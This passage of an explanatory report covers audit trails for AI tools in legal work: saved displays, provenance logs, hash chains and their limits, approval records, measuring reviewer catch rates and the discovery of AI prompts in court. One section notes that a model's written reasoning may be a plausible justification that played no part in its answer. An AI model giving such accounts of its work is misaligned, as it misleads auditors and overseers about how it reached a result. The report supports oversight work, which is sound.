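An organisation's own decisions also belong in the record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes storing each approval with its owner, reason, scope and supporting documents. It also proposes a "risk waiver", which records that someone has set aside a normal control for a limited time or purpose. If the legal aid office stopped second reviews during a staff shortage, a waiver would show who allowed it and until when.

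### Saving the display

An auditor without a saved display could ask the system the same question again, but the answer may differ. The vendor may have changed the model or the search index. The law may also have changed, and as Williams points out, an unchanged tool can then begin to give outdated answers. A confidence score based on repeated answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

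In the appeal case, suppose the vendor adds a note about federal agencies in July, after the adviser has seen a score of 94% and no warning. An auditor who repeats the question in September sees the 60-day rule and a red warning, and wrongly concludes that the adviser ignored both. An auditor can make the same mistake with a citator flag that was added to a case after the adviser relied on it.

The layout matters too, because a reader may not have seen a note hidden behind an icon. A screenshot preserves the layout, while structured data is easier to search and count, so a product used for deadlines might store both.

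### Published formats and replay

Several research groups have published formats for such records. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes an open-source library that Nakrani wrote to log the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion. It has six types of event:

- **Source:** a document or dataset, such as the text of Rule 4.
- **Retrieval:** the passages that a search selected.
- **Transformation:** a data-processing step, such as converting a scanned page to text.
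- **Inference:** a model's output, such as the draft answer.
- **Decision:** a conclusion, here that the time to appeal has run out.
- **Attestation:** a person's sign-off on an earlier event.

Each event links to the earlier ones it depends on. An auditor can start at the conclusion and follow the links back to the passage it is based on.

Ojewale and colleagues give every event the same core fields, including its time, actor and type, identifiers for the model and dataset, and space for further details. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, to record which evidence supports each claim, which model version drafted it and who approved or changed it.

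Neither Nakrani's event types nor Ojewale and colleagues' core fields specifically cover what appeared on the reader's screen or which links the reader opened. A legal product would have to add these as further details.

How a system organises its records can matter as much as what it saves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tests this with 44 records left by AI agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acted as auditor and had to find specified evidence, with the same limit on lookups each time.

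| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage of work, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 |

The replay reran the validation checks and the tests on past market data, but reused the AI judge's saved proposal instead of generating a new one. A legal product could likewise keep the model's answer fixed and rerun the ordinary software around it, such as the quotation search and the calculation of the displayed score. If the recalculated score were 76% but the saved display showed 94%, the auditor would have found a software fault.

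These results come from one financial system and an AI auditor. A lawyer with more time might do better than the AI with disorganised files, but probably could not make up for records that were never saved.

### What a fingerprint proves

A fingerprint, or hash, is a fixed-length code that software computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. If the saved text of Rule 4 still produces the code in the record, the auditor has the same text that the system logged.

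Both logging systems also chain the codes together. In Nakrani's version:

Hash of event *n* = SHA-256(content of event *n*, its position, hash of event *n* − 1)

Changing an early event changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next event. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change, as expected from its design. Recording took only about 22 millionths of a second per event, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

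A valid chain still leaves several things unproved:

- **Truth.** A wrong deadline has as valid a hash as a right one.
- **Relevance.** The text of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) can match its hash perfectly and still be the wrong rule for this appeal.
- **Completeness.** If the software never logged the dismissed note, the chain has no gap where it should have been.
- **Honesty of the owner.** Someone who controls the whole log can alter an event and recompute every later hash.

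The last problem matters when a vendor or law firm produces its own log to defend itself. One remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with an independent timestamping service, so that a rewritten chain would no longer match it. Nakrani leaves this for a future version, while Ojewale and colleagues include it as an option.

A hash mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, because a new page footer in a later download of the same rule also changes the hash. No one can recover a document from its hash, so the office has to keep the text if it wants an auditor to read it.

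### The model's account of its reasoning

Some systems write out their reasoning before or after an answer. An auditor should keep this text, especially if the user saw it and may have relied on it, but it doesn't prove how the model reached the answer. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, and may give a plausible justification that played no part in the result.

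Ojewale and colleagues note that audit trails in general have a similar limit, because they show the order of events but not whether one event caused another. A log can prove that the search returned Rule 4(a)(1)(A) before the model wrote "30 days", but the model might have written "30 days" without that result.

The auditor can get better evidence by running the saved question again with the rule removed, and then with a private company in place of the Department. If the answer is 30 days every time, the opponent's identity probably made no difference, even if it appears as a factor in the written reasoning. The test requires the same model version, so the auditor can't run it if the vendor has withdrawn that version. It also requires several runs of each variant, because answers can vary by chance.

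### Recording an approval

Casefriend, which makes software for law firms, sells a feature called Caisey Provenance that records attorneys' approvals of text from its AI assistant, Caisey. Caisey summarises case documents and answers questions about them. An attorney who clicks "Approve" affirms that they have reviewed both the AI text and the underlying document. The system then stores the attorney's name, the date and the source documents, and adds an "Attorney Approved" badge that everyone at the firm can see. Only attorneys whose licence Casefriend has verified can approve an item or remove an approval.

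This lets a firm tell who took responsibility for a summary, which documents it came from and whether it has been approved. But Casefriend's description mentions no record of the pages the attorney opened, the changes they made or the time they spent. Without such a record, an auditor couldn't tell whether the attorney read every page or approved the summary after ten seconds.

The feature is also meant to save firms from reviewing the same AI output repeatedly. Colleagues may rely on the badge instead of checking the output, which makes an approval more valuable but also more harmful if it is mistaken. An approval can also go out of date when someone adds a document to the case file. A fuller record would tie each approval to one version of the text and the file. It would also list everyone who had relied on the approval, so that the firm could warn them if the attorney withdrew it.

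Other records can help show what a reviewer did. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026) calls draft histories, document metadata, emails between clerks and prompt logs "process evidence", and considers it the best available evidence of whether someone used AI. A draft history that shows an adviser changing 30 days to 60 is good evidence that the review worked. If the history shows no changes, either the draft was right or the adviser missed an error.

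### Measuring performance from the logs

#### Approval rates

Williams reports that New York guidance for legal aid organisations suggests tracking the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept the first time. A high share may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient, so two hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 answers and approve 92% of them may have done so for different reasons.

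| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the tool | 950 | 750 |
| Right answers approved | 912 | 735 |
| Wrong answers from the tool | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong answers approved | 8 | 185 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 92% |
| Catch rate | 84% | 26% |

Office B passes on 23 times as many wrong answers as Office A, but their approval logs look the same. An auditor can tell the offices apart only by finding out which answers were wrong.

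#### Scores, links and notes

An office could test whether confidence scores are calibrated by counting how many answers users later corrected at each score. This will usually undercount errors, because some go unnoticed. The undercount may be worst for high scores, if people check those answers least.

A random recheck avoids much of this bias. Suppose 500 answers had scores of 90% or more, and users later corrected ten of them, or 2%. A lawyer who can't see the scores then rechecks 50 of the 500, chosen at random, and finds six wrong, or 12%. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%, but even 6% is three times the 2% that users corrected.

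The share of answers for which users open a link is easy to measure and shows whether people use the feature at all, but not whether they read or understood the page. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people who opened a source under a wrong answer still accepted the answer.

An office can count how often reviewers change a claim after seeing a note about it. A low figure could mean that reviewers ignore good notes or that they rightly dismiss bad ones. An expert would have to judge a sample of the notes to tell which. The office could then report separate figures for valid and false notes.

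#### Deliberately inserted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Liu and colleagues tested automated citation checkers this way, and an office could use the same design for its staff:

1. A lawyer takes answers from closed matters and confirms that they are right.
2. The lawyer puts one realistic error into some of them and leaves the others unchanged.
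3. Reviewers receive both kinds in their usual display. They know that tests take place but not which answers are tests.
4. The software stops every test answer from reaching a client or court.
5. The office counts the errors caught and the sound answers accepted, and tells the reviewers what they missed.

Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 inserted errors. The catch rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%, but another 40 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion, gives a plausible range:

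Range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.65, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.698 ± 0.155) ÷ 1.096, or about 50% to 78%. The office can't tell from this test whether its reviewers miss a quarter of errors or half. If they had caught 260 of 400 errors, the range would narrow to about 60% to 70%.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If one careless reviewer handled 10 of the 40, the real uncertainty is greater.

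The overall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of error. This invented breakdown adds up to the same 26.

| Inserted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Altered quotation | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Misgrounded citation | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Omitted exception | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

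The test used equal numbers of each type of error, but the tool's real errors may not be evenly split. If 40% of them were omissions, 40% were misgrounded citations and the rest were divided equally between the other two types, the expected catch rate would be 50% instead of 65%. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own, so the most useful ones copy mistakes the tool has made.

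### Confidentiality, retention and surveillance

A complete record contains much of what a client would want to keep private. Of the 18 lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed, 14 raised confidentiality as a limit on using AI to check facts. One said lawyers must obey a client who forbids AI, however secure the tool is. Another uses software to remove names and identity numbers, but still checks the result by hand because the software isn't precise enough.

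Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access controls. But redaction can remove the evidence an auditor needs. If the software deletes the parties' names from the appeal question, the record no longer shows that the opponent was a federal agency.

Deletion causes a similar conflict. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado allowed the parties to upload confidential material from the lawsuit to an AI tool only if a contract bars the provider from training on it and gives them the right to delete it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point for AI Data*). If a log contains the full text, deleting that text breaks the log's chain. If the chain contains only hashes, the firm can delete the text and keep the chain intact, but an auditor can no longer read what the system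 relied on.

Lebovits, a New York judge, reports that the Microsoft tools approved for the state's courts log prompts and responses and retain them for audit and for document searches in lawsuits. Williams describes the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records that are open to audit and disclosure. The policy in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) sets no retention period, whereas the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The New York policy bars staff from entering filed documents into public AI tools, even when the documents are public, partly because a court may later seal the case. An audit log that copies such documents would also need a way to seal them.

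If managers use records of pages opened and time spent to rate staff, reviewers have a reason to open every link and leave it on the screen, which makes the records a worse measure of how carefully they read. An office could reduce this problem by telling staff what it logs, reporting catch rates for teams instead of individuals, and keeping test results out of disciplinary decisions. A provider could also use logs against members of the public. If a tenant relies on a wrong answer, for example, the provider could argue that the loss was the tenant's own fault because the log shows that the tenant never opened the source.

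### Disclosure in litigation

An opponent in a lawsuit may demand the logs. The two main protections that may apply under American law are attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT prompts, uploads and outputs. Under the New York rule the judge applied, material prepared solely for litigation stays private unless the other side shows a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lebovits stresses that the ruling did not create a general privilege for AI prompts.

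Other courts are divided. The table draws on Fischer's summary of three earlier rulings; on two law firm articles, Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) and Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, for Texas and Massachusetts; and on Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) for Connecticut.

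| Ruling | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February 2026 | A self-represented litigant | Protected |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, February 2026 | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 2026 | A self-represented litigant | Protected |
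| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June 2026 | A litigant | Protected |
| *Assini v Hayward*, New York trial court, June 2026 | A self-represented litigant | Protected, with exceptions |
| Massachusetts trial court | A litigant | Not protected |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, federal court in Connecticut, November 2026 | An expert witness's team | Prompts must be disclosed |

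The courts split partly because of who used the tool and why. According to the law firm Dechert, the *Heppner* court refused work-product protection because the defendant's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. For a person without a lawyer, the only strategy the documents could reveal is their own. The Massachusetts court took a narrower view and held that ChatGPT was not the litigant's "representative" under the state's rule.

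The Connecticut case shows the risk of keeping an incomplete record. An expert for an environmental group used GPT-4o as what the expert called "a sieve" to filter documents, then reviewed the ones it selected. Minerva26 reports that the court treated the prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and that the other side is entitled to examine that basis. The group must hand over the prompts by 18 December 2026, but it had already told its opponent that it had stored no experimental prompts.

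None of these rulings concerns an audit log that a firm keeps for every matter. Such a log might not qualify for protection under the New York rule, because the firm would keep it partly for quality control and not solely for a lawsuit. A firm could limit what it exposes by storing prompts, which may reveal strategy, separately from the list of sources retrieved and opened. It could then produce the list to show that a lawyer had opened Rule 4 before filing, and ask the court to protect the prompts.
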